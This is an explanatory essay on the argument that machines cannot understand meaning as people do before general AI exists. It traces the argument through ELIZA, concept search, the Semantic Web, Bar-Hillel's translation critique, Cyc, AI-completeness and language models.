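# The argument that computers cannot match human understanding of meaning before artificial general intelligence exists

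## What the argument says and where it comes from

Many people who build or write about language software believe that no computer will match human understanding of meaning until artificial general intelligence exists. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system that can do most or all of the cognitive tasks people can do. Narrow AI, by contrast, is built or trained for one task or a few related tasks, such as filtering spam or playing chess. On this view, the language software in everyday use, from search engines to chatbots, produces suitable words without any understanding of what they mean.

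The dispute is about semantics, the meaning of words and sentences as opposed to their form. Semantic technology is the industry's name for software meant to work with meanings as well as strings of letters. Much of it relies on ontologies, which in computing are formal lists of the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. A hospital's ontology might state that a nurse is an employee and that a patient occupies a bed.

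### The argument in steps

Put as carefully as its defenders could wish, the argument goes like this:

1. To grasp what people mean takes open-ended knowledge of the world, of other people and of what they are trying to get done.
2. Only a general intelligence has such knowledge.
3. Existing language software gets its results by other means, and those means are tricks.
4. People do not agree on what words mean, so there is no fixed table of meanings for engineers to build into a lesser machine.

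Therefore no computer will match people at understanding meaning until AGI exists.

The conclusion follows from steps 1 and 2 alone if they are true and step 2 covers every machine that anyone could build, not just those built so far. Steps 3 and 4 are replies to two obvious objections. The first is that some software already seems to understand meaning. The second is that someone could write down once what every word means and give this dictionary to a machine with no general intelligence. SmartData Collective's *Tackling Human Intelligence*, a post by a Semantic Web practitioner, gives an everyday example of how a word's meaning can vary. "Football" may mean Australian Rules in Australia, soccer in England and Gaelic football in Ireland, so a program that gathers the weekend's performances by "football full backs" from across the web may mix up three different games.

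Step 4 is slightly at odds with the conclusion, because if people do not agree on meanings, it is unclear what a machine would have to do to match them. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, recognized this problem early. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), he wrote that each person's beliefs come out of a whole life's experience, and so "there can be no total understanding and no absolutely reliable test of understanding." People understand one another only "to within acceptable tolerances", and what is acceptable depends on the purpose of the conversation. He therefore argued that it is too much to require a sentence to call up the same imagery in the machine as in the speaker, because by that standard no human being understands any other. He did agree that a program that understood language in the most general sense was beyond the means of the time.

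### What "until" and "understanding" can mean

The word "until" covers three different claims, and people slip between them easily.

The claim may express a definition. Raggett (2023), in *Human like AI*, a set of slides for the web's standards body, the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), defines AGI as a program able to "understand or learn any intellectual task" that a human being can. This makes understanding part of AGI, so no machine without understanding can be AGI. But the argument depends on the converse, that no machine short of AGI can understand. A definition implies the converse only if it makes human-level understanding sufficient for AGI, so that the first machine to understand as people do would count as AGI. No evidence could then count against the claim, but nobody could use it to predict what machines will be able to do. Not every definition mentions understanding. *GPT-3,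 Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) describes AGI by its breadth, as reasoning broadly without separate training for every task.

"Until" may instead mean that understanding language depends on the abilities that make an intelligence general, such as common sense about objects and other minds. This is an empirical claim, and a machine that followed any conversation as well as a person does but could not plan a journey or learn a new trade would refute it. Douglas Lenat describes some evidence for the claim in *Cyc and the Quest to Solve Common Sense Reasoning in AI*, an interview about his long effort to give computers common sense. He and his colleagues at Stanford worked on language programs, robots and expert systems, all of which had impressive early successes and then failed because they lacked general knowledge of the world. The shared cause of failure in such different projects gives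 the claim some support, although this is one man's recollection and concerns an earlier generation of programs.

"Until" may instead be a forecast that no system will match human understanding of meaning before somebody builds AGI. The forecast could come true by luck if AGI simply came sooner, even if matching people didn't depend on it. Checking the forecast also requires deciding when AGI has arrived, and people already disagree about that. An essay in *Nature* held that AGI is already here. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object that such claims mistake high benchmark scores for flexibility in the real world. If the essay is right, the forecast no longer rules anything out.

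The dependence claim is the one worth debating, because it is not true by definition, and if it is true, the forecast follows.

"Understanding" is also ambiguous. It can mean functional understanding, which is the ability to draw the right inferences from what someone says and act on it appropriately, in unfamiliar cases as well as ordinary ones. For example, a colleague who is told that the 8:15 train isn't running, and understands, will leave earlier or warn whoever is waiting at the other end. "Understanding" can also mean having states with intrinsic meaning, which is meaning for the system itself and not only for the people who read its output. A printed timetable has no intrinsic meaning because it means something only to the people who read it.

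Steps 1 and 2 are most naturally about functional understanding, since knowledge of the world matters there for what it lets a listener infer and do. Step 3 can be about either functional understanding or intrinsic meaning. A critic who shows that a program fails on unfamiliar sentences is questioning its functional understanding, but one who accepts that its answers are right, on familiar and unfamiliar questions alike, and still calls them a trick must have intrinsic meaning in mind. Both complaints may be fair, but they need different evidence, so an argument that starts with one and ends with the other does not establish its conclusion.

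### How the supposed tricks work

Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at MIT in the early 1960s. People often call it the first chatbot, although according to *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) he intended it as a platform for research into conversation between people and machines. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes how the program works. It reads a typed sentence from left to right and looks up each word in a dictionary of keywords. Keywords can be ranked, and a higher-ranked keyword replaces a lower-ranked one. At a comma or full stop, the program discards the text that follows if it has already found a keyword, or the text that came before if it has not, so it only ever works on a single phrase. Each keyword has decomposition rules, which are templates that split the phrase into pieces, and each decomposition rule has reassembly rules, which make a reply from those pieces.

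The template (0 YOU 0 ME), in which 0 stands for any number of words, splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". The reassembly rule (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU) replaces the 3 with the third piece, producing "What makes you think I hate you". If the sentence had ended at "hate", the template would not have matched, and the program would have tried others, the last of which matches any sentence. When the program finds no keyword, it types a stock remark or a reply it made from an earlier sentence.

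None of this depends on what the words mean. Weizenbaum gave the example of a template that turns "I am BLAH" into "How long have you been BLAH", whatever BLAH is. It answers "I am very unhappy these days" with a question that sounds sympathetic, and it would answer "I am the river Danube" the same way. The best-known set of rules imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking. In the sample conversation that Weizenbaum published, every reply except the last responds only to the line just before it, so readers who see a connection among those replies have supplied it themselves.

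ELIZA is a very good case for step 3, though not quite as pure a one as its reputation suggests. For the version he described in 1967, Weizenbaum added a calculator to much the same keyword system and wrote rules to reveal misunderstandings, which the therapist version had hidden. A user told the program that the radius of a ball was 10 and asked for its area. The program asked whether it could assume that a ball is a circle, and the user typed no. It then asked about a sphere. When the user said yes, it applied a formula the user had typed in earlier and gave 1256.6359. Weizenbaum held that programs like this "understood what they were being told" by the test people apply to one another, which is whether they ask relevant questions and end up with the right answer. That is functional understanding, though in a very narrow domain.

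By about 1990, vendors were selling businesses concept search, a response to the familiar complaint that search engines match words when people want ideas. A company called Verity marketed its Topic Search as a way to capture the knowledge of a firm's employees, but the product was actually a weighted thesaurus arranged in a hierarchy. The customer defined topics, linked each one to terms and other topics, and gave each link a weight. When someone searched for a topic, the engine searched for its terms, used the weights to score the results, and ranked them.

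Suppose a marine insurer defines the topic "shipwreck" by two smaller topics, each worth half the score. "Vessel" contains the terms ship (weight 1.0), tanker (0.9) and trawler (0.8). "Sinking" contains sank (1.0), capsized (0.9) and aground (0.8). Each smaller topic counts only its highest-weighted term that appears in the text.

| Text | Vessel | Sinking | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trawler capsized off Skagen. | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.85 |
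| The tanker driver's spirits sank. | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.95 |
| All hands drowned in the storm. | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The engine finds the document about the trawler, which a plain search for the word "shipwreck" would have missed. But it ranks the one about a gloomy lorry driver higher and misses the one about the drowned crew. Better weights and more terms would fix these three cases but not others like them. People also have to define the topics. According to a story from the search trade, Canada's Department of Justice bought Verity's engine and asked a committee of senior lawyers to agree on its terms and topics, but the committee never came back with an answer. On the sceptical view, an engine that could match what a document is about to what a question is about could also pass the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in typed conversation that it is human.

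The Semantic Web approached the problem from the opposite end. Its designers, led by the web's inventor Tim Berners-Lee, wanted people to publish data in a form that machines could combine without having to read prose. The system needs structured collections of information and sets of inference rules, as Scientific American's *The Semantic Web* (2001) explained to a general readership. The basic unit of information is the triple, a statement made of a subject, a predicate and an object. Among the samples in W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* are "Bob is a person" and "Bob is a friend of Alice". One standard rule, which course slides from UMBC give in a line, is that all instances of a class are instances of its superclass. In symbols:

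(x, is a, C) and (C, is a subclass of, D) together give (x, is a, D).

If someone adds the triple "person is a subclass of mammal", the software deduces that Bob is a mammal, which nobody had typed in. The deduction is sound, but it would work just as well with nonsense syllables in place of "Bob", "person" and "mammal", because the rule depends only on which symbols occur where.

Problems arise when the statements are the kind people ordinarily make. Clay Shirky (2003) used himself as an example in *The Semantic Web, Syllogism, and Worldview*. The creator of shirky.com lives in Brooklyn, and people who live in Brooklyn have a Brooklyn accent, so the creator of shirky.com must have a Brooklyn accent. Shirky does not have one. Any human reader takes the statement about accents as a loose generalization, but nothing in its form marks it as one.

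Whether this is a trick depends on what the builders promised, and several of them promised little. The *Scientific American* article limited the machines' comprehension to "semantic documents and data, not human speech and writings". Booth's *Approach 1*, in a slide deck for the W3C, described teaching computers to understand meaning as a task for artificial intelligence, warned of hard problems, and said this was not the Semantic Web's approach. In MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines*, Berners-Lee called the project "something quite mechanical" and left AI in the strong sense for later. It is hard to accuse these builders of a trick, since they explained the mechanism and disclaimed human-like understanding. Enthusiasts were less careful. KMWorld's *The dream of the Semantic Web* recalls an initial vision of data put together in ways that "understood the relationships", and a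 supporter writing for Semantic Focus (2007) looked forward to a "weak AI" that would simulate the thought process of deriving meaning from documents.

A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, with no handwritten keyword templates, thesaurus or triples. It is first trained to predict text. The network takes a passage and gives a probability to every possible next piece. If it gave probability p to the piece that came next, its error is −log p, which is about 1.61 when p is 0.2 and 0.69 when p is 0.5. Training adjusts the numbers to reduce this error over an enormous body of writing. To generate text, the model draws a piece at random according to its probabilities, adds it to the passage and predicts again. David Poole, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, gave largely the same account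 of the 2020 model GPT-3 in Shkotin's *N. Chomsky interview* (2022), a thread on a mailing list for people who work on ontologies. He estimated that somebody who read a 400-page book every day would need over 2,000 years to get through GPT-3's training text. Developers usually train the model further, on examples of good answers and on feedback about its own answers, so that it follows instructions and does not merely continue a passage.

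### Where the argument took shape

No known text sets out all four steps and the conclusion together, and the exact formulation, which refers to parlor tricks and to waiting for general intelligence, has no known single source. The argument has its roots in early work on machine translation. People who worked on search and the Semantic Web in the 2000s commonly discussed its parts.

People who made this argument had seen products disappoint. In 2008 the search specialist behind the blog The Noisy Channel heard talks by Powerset and hakia, two companies that hoped to improve web search by analysing language. He had used Powerset's private test version for months and saw no evidence that it beat keyword search. When he asked how the company measured its results, the speaker would not say. One of his readers typed Powerset's demonstration queries into Google during the talk and found none that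 Powerset handled better. The test was informal, but the result is more telling because Powerset had chosen the queries. The blogger also doubted the goal itself, because he thought natural languages were poor tools for communication even between people.

ArnoldIT's *Answering Questions* (2008) comes close to steps 1 and 2. The search commentator wrote that semantic processing would work only if programmers got software to "think like a human", preferably an expert attuned to what other people intend when they ask a question, and that this was "akin to squaring a circle". The software engineer Adam Bosworth, as reported on the blog Earning My Turns (2007), gave a similar reason why natural language had failed as a way to query databases or write spreadsheets: "Humans expect a human level of comprehension". His remedy reverses step 4. He advised starting with a fuzzy problem that no human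 can resolve either, such as search. A machine's rough answer may be good enough there, since people have no exact answer of their own.

Doubts about the Semantic Web had more to do with artificial intelligence. Shirky thought the project had taken up "the old Artificial Intelligence project in a new context", describing the world in a way that suited machines because they could not think about it. He also thought that a single shared ontology was bound to fail. In BitWorking's *Meaning, Semantics and RDF* (2003), a developer found it telling that Berners-Lee had raised the subject of AI only to set it aside, even though he was describing meaning. The short post that gave the football example also discusses an article by Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, who argued that machines would not overtake human intelligence as soon as the futurist Ray Kurzweil expected.

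People in the field were not much more confident. At the 2009 Semantic Technology Conference in San Jose, the business news site Vator took the field's goal to be software that discerns meaning like a human, and asked people there how old the technology was in human terms. Answers ranged from two years old to adolescent. Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, would not give it a consistent mental age, saying it was far ahead of any human in some areas and behind a typical three-year-old in others. His answer makes it harder to treat "matching" people as reaching a point on a single scale.

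The clearest uses of the phrase "parlor trick" are about language models. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of such systems, told *New Scientist*, "These are like parlour tricks." The Intrinsic Perspective's *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* quotes the remark and rebuts it, arguing that the models had gone on to do things Marcus had expected to defeat them, including logical inference. *Against LLM Reductionism* replies more moderately that the charge of "clever parlour tricks" is often true, but not always. Lenat likened the programs he knew at Stanford to a clever dog performing tricks. Cognitive World's *Sometimes the Veneer of Intelligence is Not Enough* applied the word to the Semantic Web's formal languages, which in its view start out too simple and then add "some tricks" to recover a little of the expressiveness they lack.

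Ontology builders used the phrase too. In the thread that Shkotin opened, one member, Azamat Abdoullaev, was inclined to agree in part that GPT-3 was a "Parlour Trick", and thought it lacked an ontology. Poole went further and concluded that it understood nothing. He had typed in that John Sowa, a fellow member of the list, would be the next pope "because", and GPT-3 had continued that Sowa was the most qualified candidate. Dan Brickley answered that the prompt contained a false premise. He gave the same model a few worked examples, each with points for and against an unlikely appointment and most with a verdict, and then asked about Sowa again. Over several runs, GPT-3 wrote that Sowa was not a cardinal, or not a priest, or not a Catholic, and its verdicts ranged from "unlikely" to "impossible". Brickley admitted that his examples leaned towards negative answers, so his test was flawed too.

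## The case that understanding language takes general intelligence

The best-known example supporting the argument's first two steps comes from machine translation. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, of the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, began working on the subject at MIT in 1951, and thought that in June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world giving it more than half his time. *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) estimated that Americans had spent about $1.5 million on it in 1958. By the end of the decade, many research groups were aiming for fully automatic translation as good as a skilled human translator's. Bar-Hillel thought they would not achieve this, and explained why with a six-word sentence.

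### The box in the pen

Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen", comes from *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to his 1960 survey. In the story, a boy called Little John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. Bar-Hillel allowed "pen" only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Anyone who knows English well picks the enclosure without noticing that there was a choice. A translator has to make the same choice, since hardly any other language will have one word for both things. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to make it, except by some arbitrary rule that would fail on the next example. His example depends on readers agreeing about what "pen" means, which fits awkwardly with step 4 of the argument.

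At the time, the usual way to resolve an ambiguous word was to look at the words around it. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum did much to start the field, had suggested that enough neighbouring words would always let someone decide what the word meant. Bar-Hillel agreed that this was true of intelligent readers, because writers write for them. He thought it a fallacy to assume the same of a computer, which has only the words. A reader also knows roughly how big things are. A toy box is much bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen, so under ordinary circumstances a box in the pen must be in a playpen. Bar-Hillel conceded that the passage might come from a fairy tale or a dream, but a reader would need some sign of that before taking the possibility seriously.

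Someone might object that the neighbouring words do help here. "Toy" goes with playpens more often than with fountain pens, so a program that merely counted which words keep company could pick the right sense. Bar-Hillel gave another pair of sentences that blocks this escape. A program that sees "inkstand" near "pen" and therefore chooses the writing tool will be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" and wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen". The two sentences contain exactly the same words. Only their order differs, and the order helps only a reader who knows something about the size of inkstands. (Researchers later built a well-known test, the Winograd schemas, out of pairs of nearly identical sentences like these.)

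When Bar-Hillel put this argument to colleagues, they first asked why they couldn't simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would then need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary, an idea he called "utterly chimerical". He argued that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows that there are exactly eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, and fewer than nine, ten, eleven and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all.

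Bar-Hillel's example of the chairs proves less than he wanted. One rule of arithmetic produces the whole infinite series of facts, and computers are good at applying such rules, so the number of facts is no obstacle in itself. He allowed that a machine might be capable of the same inferences as a person. His better point was that nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw them when an intelligent person would. A host who expects ten guests and hears that there are eight chairs looks for two more, without working out that eight is less than four thousand. Mallery (1988), in *Thinking About Foreign Policy*, a review of AI for political scientists, described the same difficulty in the rule-based programs of the 1980s. The possible combinations of rules and facts can grow exponentially as more are added, and a program with no way to pick out the relevant ones will spend all its time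 on useless conclusions.

### Why most of the way is not nearly there

Bar-Hillel admitted he had no idea how often sentences like his occur, and he was ready to believe some scientific articles contained none. But he thought researchers were misled by their progress with the easier ambiguities, and he used arithmetic to show how.

Take a Russian sentence of twenty words, many of which have more than one possible English rendering. By his reckoning the combinations come to a few tens of thousands. Suppose that a program settles sixteen of the words and leaves four with three renderings each. The number of possible translations is now

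3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81.

The program has eliminated more than 99 per cent of the combinations, but a fifth of the words are still undecided because they are the hard ones. Bar-Hillel borrowed the name "80% fallacy" for the mistake of thinking such a problem is almost solved. The last 20 per cent of the work takes many times the effort that went into the first 80 per cent, and he expected a few per cent to remain out of reach whatever anyone did. He guessed that the methods of the day left at least five or six words in every twenty unresolved.

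He still thought translators should use a partly automatic system rather than wait for a more general machine. He complained that research groups had persuaded themselves and their sponsors to hold out for "the real thing" when such a system was already within reach. The machine would do what it could and a human editor would do the rest, and he thought translation centres of this kind could be running within three to five years. He also wanted the machine to show the editor several renderings when it couldn't determine which was right, because always printing the most frequent one would produce smooth, grammatical English with nothing to warn the reader where it was wrong.

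Bar-Hillel did not quite rule out every possible machine, despite the word "imaginable". His survey mentions that the MIT group still hoped for full automation. He predicted that its members would have to study machines that learn, because he did not believe that a machine unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", could ever translate consistently well. In his conclusion he called speculation about learning machines exciting but left it aside. His demonstration is therefore strongest against programs that contain only the knowledge their makers write into them, which were the only kind anyone had at the time.

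### Writing the encyclopedia

In 1984, Douglas Lenat started a project called Cyc to write the encyclopedia by hand and give machines the common sense they lacked. He points out that a person who gives an answer can usually also give the reason for it, and the reason behind that reason, for several layers. People rarely need the deeper layers, but they fall back on them when something unexpected happens.

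Lenat recalls asking about half a dozen eminent colleagues how many pieces of knowledge a machine would need to cover what people expect strangers to know already. They used different methods, but all arrived at about a million. One multiplied the number of words a fluent speaker knows by the number of things worth saying about each. Another counted the statements in a short encyclopedia article about grebes, a kind of waterfowl, and multiplied by the number of articles. Someone else estimated how many things a ten-year-old could have stored, assuming that people can commit perhaps one thing to long-term memory every thirty seconds. (At that rate the answer is actually about seven million, if the child is awake for sixteen hours a day.) Writing a million entries would have taken one person one or two centuries. Cyc turned out to need tens of millions, and its staff spent a couple of thousand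 person-years writing them.

The Cyc staff found the entries by looking for what writers leave out. If a text says that Fred Smith robbed a bank and then that he was sentenced to twenty years in prison, the reader infers that he was caught, tried and found guilty. If the next sentence begins with "The judge", the phrase refers to the judge at that trial. The example extends Bar-Hillel's point from odd cases to ordinary prose, because none of its words is ambiguous in the way "pen" is. The staff also kept each entry as general as possible. For example, they told Cyc that two biological groups almost certainly have no members in common unless one is known to include the other. That rule covers every such pair, so they did not add a separate entry saying that no mouse is a moose.

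By the time of the interview, nearly four decades into the project, Lenat considered the common-sense part almost finished. If he was right, size did not make the universal encyclopedia impossible. General rules can replace an unlimited number of particular facts, as they do for people in the example of the chairs.

Cyc keeps its knowledge in formal logic, so a program must convert a sentence into formal logic before it can use that knowledge to interpret the sentence. Bar-Hillel had warned that turning ordinary sentences into a symbolic language is generally harder than translating them into another natural language. The conversion requires choosing a sense for "pen" before Cyc's knowledge can help. A program could convert the sentence both ways and reject the version in which a toy box is inside a fountain pen, which would work well for one ambiguous word. It would be much less practical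 for a sentence with tens of thousands of combined readings, each of which the program must check against tens of millions of rules. Lenat recognized both problems. He listed among the questions his approach had to answer how to get information from English into logic and how to reach a conclusion in a tenth of a second rather than ten thousand years.

### What "AI-complete" means

Nothing so far shows that a machine that could read could also do everything else. People in the search industry came closer to claiming this in 2003, when they said that a truly intelligent search engine could also pass the Turing test. They reasoned that only a human expert can match documents to questions based on what the documents are about.

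As it stands, the claim is too hasty, because knowing what a text is about takes less than being able to discuss it. Librarians regularly find the right book on topology for readers whose questions they couldn't answer. Still, the claim came with sensible practical advice, much like Bar-Hillel's, to improve the statistics and the descriptive labels on documents and not to count on AI.

According to this claim, anyone who solves one problem, getting a computer to understand language, has also solved another, building general intelligence. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a reduction, and they can often make it exact. Suppose a program takes a list of guests, with a record of who knows whom, and a number k, and finds k guests who all know one another, if there are any. A host who wants k guests who are all strangers can use the same program. She makes a new list that records every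 pair of acquaintances as strangers and every pair of strangers as acquaintances, then runs the program on it. The guests it picks are all strangers to one another. For 100 guests she has 4,950 pairs to switch, which is trivial for a computer. Anyone who can solve the first problem quickly can therefore solve hers quickly too, so the first problem is at least as hard as hers.

Both guest-list problems are NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly, where "quickly" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP reduces to it quickly. Nobody knows a quick method for any NP-complete problem, but a quick method for one would give a quick method for all of them. Showing that a problem is NP-complete takes a formal proof, in which somebody has to produce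 the reduction, as the data science podcast Data Skeptic explains.

"AI-complete" is a play on this term and is usually attributed to the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo in the 1980s. In the Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, the entry *AI-complete* (2003) applies the term to problems whose solution presupposes "the synthesis of a human-level intelligence". One example is building a system that understands and speaks a language as well as a person does. According to the entry, such problems may look separable from the rest of AI, but every attempt to solve them as of 2003 had failed because of the amount of context and intelligence they seem to require. The 1991 edition has the same sentence, dated 1991. Mallery used the term more cautiously. He wrote in a footnote that only a full solution to language processing would require a full solution to AI, and he expected increasingly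 sophisticated partial systems along the way.

The 1992 *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*, as quoted in Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy*, argued that because understanding language requires encyclopedic knowledge, "a complete Natural Language system will also be a complete Intelligent system". The conclusion doesn't follow, because an intelligent system might need more than encyclopedic knowledge. A proof by reduction would have to show how to turn any task that requires intelligence into a task of understanding language.

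Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, defined AI-complete problems using an imagined "Human Oracle", a function that can compute whatever any human mind can compute. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and every other problem the oracle can solve can be converted into it quickly. He argued that the Turing test qualifies because a judge can pose any of those problems as a question and expect the solution as the reply. He argued that question answering also qualifies, because a system that answers questions as well as the oracle does could take the Turing test, provided that a question may refer back to earlier ones. Chess doesn't qualify because the starting position of a chessboard can hold only a little information.

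People still use "AI-complete" loosely, despite Yampolskiy's definitions. *AI complete*, an entry in the glossary of the online forum LessWrong, says that people mostly use the term to convey how hard a problem feels. "Understand this paragraph" lacks the exact input and exact test for a right answer that the guest-list problem has. Yampolskiy describes a 2003 attempt at a definition that counted a problem as hard if no existing program solved it and AI researchers agreed that it was hard. By that standard, a problem can stop being hard when a new program solves it, even though the problem itself hasn't changed. Machine translation was long a standard example of an AI-complete problem, and people now routinely use language models for it.

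### Does reading take everything else?

The idea behind the reduction doesn't depend on Yampolskiy's definitions. Suppose a system could correctly answer every question about every text. It could read the blood results of a patient who has had a fever for nine days and correctly diagnose her illness, or read the statement of a theorem and prove it. People can pose almost any problem in words, so this system could do almost anything that people do by thinking. It would be a general intelligence by any reasonable definition.

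But no human reader is like the system in the thought experiment. Most people who read the page of blood results would understand the question and have no idea of the answer. They would know that it asks for the name of an illness, that nine days is a long time to have a fever and that the answer is urgent. They would still count as understanding English. Human-level understanding of a text therefore can't include the ability to solve every problem the text might pose, so a machine could match it without being that system. Bar-Hillel's own standard was similarly modest. By "high quality" he meant the work of an average qualified translator, who sometimes makes mistakes.

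Yampolskiy's proof has the same weakness, because his oracle pools the abilities of everyone alive, while a machine in a Turing test has to pass for one person. If it diagnosed the fever, proved the theorem and then chatted in any language the judge tried, the judge would know it was not an ordinary person. Yampolskiy also mentions an oracle that gives the average of all human answers. A test based on that oracle would be fairer to the machine, but passing it would not show that the machine could do what specialists do, since the average answer to a specialist's question is presumably bad.

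A better version of the argument starts from the fact that people learn from what they read. Someone who reads the rules of an unfamiliar card game can then say whether a move is legal. If the game was invented that morning, no encyclopedia could have held the answer. Texts can describe an unlimited number of new games, tax rules and machines, so a computer that reads as well as a person must be able to learn new tasks from words alone, at least short and simple ones. This ability is a good part of what people mean by general intelligence, and it fits Bar-Hillel's hunch that a good translating machine would have to learn.

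Even so, understanding a description usually takes less intelligence than doing the thing described. Lenat tells of driving behind a rubbish truck when its back burst open and bags went everywhere. With cars all around, he and his wife had a split second to choose between braking, swerving and driving over something. The large rubbish bag ahead of them might have had anything in it, so they ran over some bags to the left from a fast-food restaurant, which would hold only foam cups and leftovers. Lenat told the story to show how unpredictable the demands on common sense are, and it does show that. But a reader can follow it without the driver's quick eyes, feel for the car and steady nerves, as long as they know what people put in each kind of bag.

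The other examples are similar. Understanding the sentence about Little John's box takes a rough idea of sizes, and understanding Fred Smith's sentence takes some knowledge of courts. A table of typical sizes would settle the first, but Bar-Hillel would rightly have replied that the next example will need a different table and that nobody can list them all in advance. This is a strong argument for step 1. A machine confined to one subject will not read as people do, and a machine with wide knowledge will still fail if it can't find the relevant part. Step 2 also requires that wide knowledge, and the ability to use it, be impossible without the other abilities that make an intelligence general, such as carrying out a long project or finding the way around a strange city.

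The failures that made the argument persuasive don't show whether the obstacle was a lack of knowledge or a lack of other abilities. The programs that Bar-Hillel criticized and those that Lenat gave up on had very little general knowledge and couldn't plan or learn much, so they would have failed either way. Finding out would require building a machine that had read about nearly everything but had few other abilities.

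## The case that language models learned meaning from text

The language models of the early 2020s were close to being that machine. GPT-3 was trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, but it could not see or move, kept no memory from one conversation to the next and could not carry out a long project. Many people think that it and its successors nevertheless learned a good deal about what words mean. On their view, training on text produced functional understanding, and nobody had to solve general intelligence first. If they are right, step 2 of the argument is false, at least for much of what people do when they understand one another.

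### How a model could tell one pen from another

In 1954 the linguist Zellig Harris proposed that words used in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Schüle (2024), in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models*, explains how language models apply this idea.

Earlier models counted how often each word followed the words before it, which works only for short stretches of text. A vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10⁵⁰ possible ten-word sequences, and no library contains more than a tiny fraction of them. Counting models therefore looked back only about three words. To predict the last word of "The box was in the pen", such a model uses only "was in the", so the word "box" has no effect on its prediction.

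A neural network gives each word a vector, a list of numbers that training adjusts. Words that appear in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. "Cot" and "playpen", for example, both appear near "baby", "toy" and "bars". Whatever the network learns from a sentence about a ball in a cot therefore also affects its predictions about a rattle in a playpen. If ten words for toys have similar vectors, and so do ten words for places to put a baby, one sentence helps the network predict a hundred combinations, most of which may never have appeared in its training text.

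"Pen" is harder, because its first vector mixes the writing tool with the enclosure. The network then revises the vector through attention, which compares each word with others in the passage and adds information from the relevant ones. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "bat", which may start with features of both sports and animals and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. In Bar-Hillel's story, "toy box" and "in" come before "pen" and could shift its vector towards the enclosure meaning. The network also keeps track of word order, which it needs for Bar-Hillel's two sentences about the inkstand.

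Training favours the right sense because the sense affects what comes next. Suppose the story continued "John climbed over the rail." To use invented numbers, a network that favoured the writing-tool sense of "pen" might give "rail" a probability of 0.001, and one that favoured the enclosure sense might give it 0.05. The error, −log p, is 6.9 for the first network and 3.0 for the second. Training therefore pushes the network towards the playpen, although nobody has labelled the correct sense.

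A model also predicts text better if it keeps track of who did what. After "Anna lent Ben her only umbrella, and by the time they had walked home in the rain, one of them was soaked, namely", the next word is probably "Anna", but only a system that registers who has the umbrella and what umbrellas are for will reliably favour it.

This shows that understanding would help with prediction, but simpler regularities help too. A network trained on enough stories about toddlers might favour playpens without representing how big things are. The mechanism makes it possible to learn meaning from text, but tests are needed to find out how much a given model has learned.

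This answer to Bar-Hillel is older than today's models. *Learning Probabilistic Models of Word Sense Disambiguation* (2007) quotes his passage about the pen and recommends learning from large amounts of ordinary text instead of supplying an impractical amount of knowledge about the world.

### Meaning as a matter of relations

Even a perfect predictor of text might seem to lack any link between words and the things they are about. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this objection with an octopus that learns to use words by eavesdropping on two people. Its skill with the word "coconut" would not help it find one. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that the story depends on the assumption that a word gets its meaning from reference, the link between the word and a thing.

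They point out that people understand "justice", "perpetual motion machine" and "aphid-sized accordion", although there is nothing to point at. Their best example is "postage stamp". Everyone can picture one, but a country could make its stamps of clear glass, a stamp for a very large package might be bigger than a house, and intelligent ants might use a scent. Nobody has considered all the things that could be stamps, so those things can't fix the word's meaning. They share a role, which is that someone pays for a stamp and attaches it to a letter to have the letter delivered. The meaning of "stamp" therefore depends on the meanings of "pay", "letter" and "deliver". When credit cards changed what counted as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with a card.

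Philosophers call this account conceptual role theory. Piantadosi and Hill illustrate it with an example from the philosopher Ned Block, the equation f = m · a. The equation states how force, mass and acceleration are related without defining any of them. Most people who use it could not say what mass ultimately is, but that doesn't make their thoughts about mass meaningless.

If meaning consists largely of relations like these, a model could plausibly learn it from text, because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. Piantadosi and Hill compare this with working out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movements. They also cite a result from physics showing that the geometry of a system with many changing quantities can sometimes be reconstructed from a record of just one of them over time. These examples show that a limited record can contain more information than it appears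 to, but they say that whether text contains enough is an empirical question.

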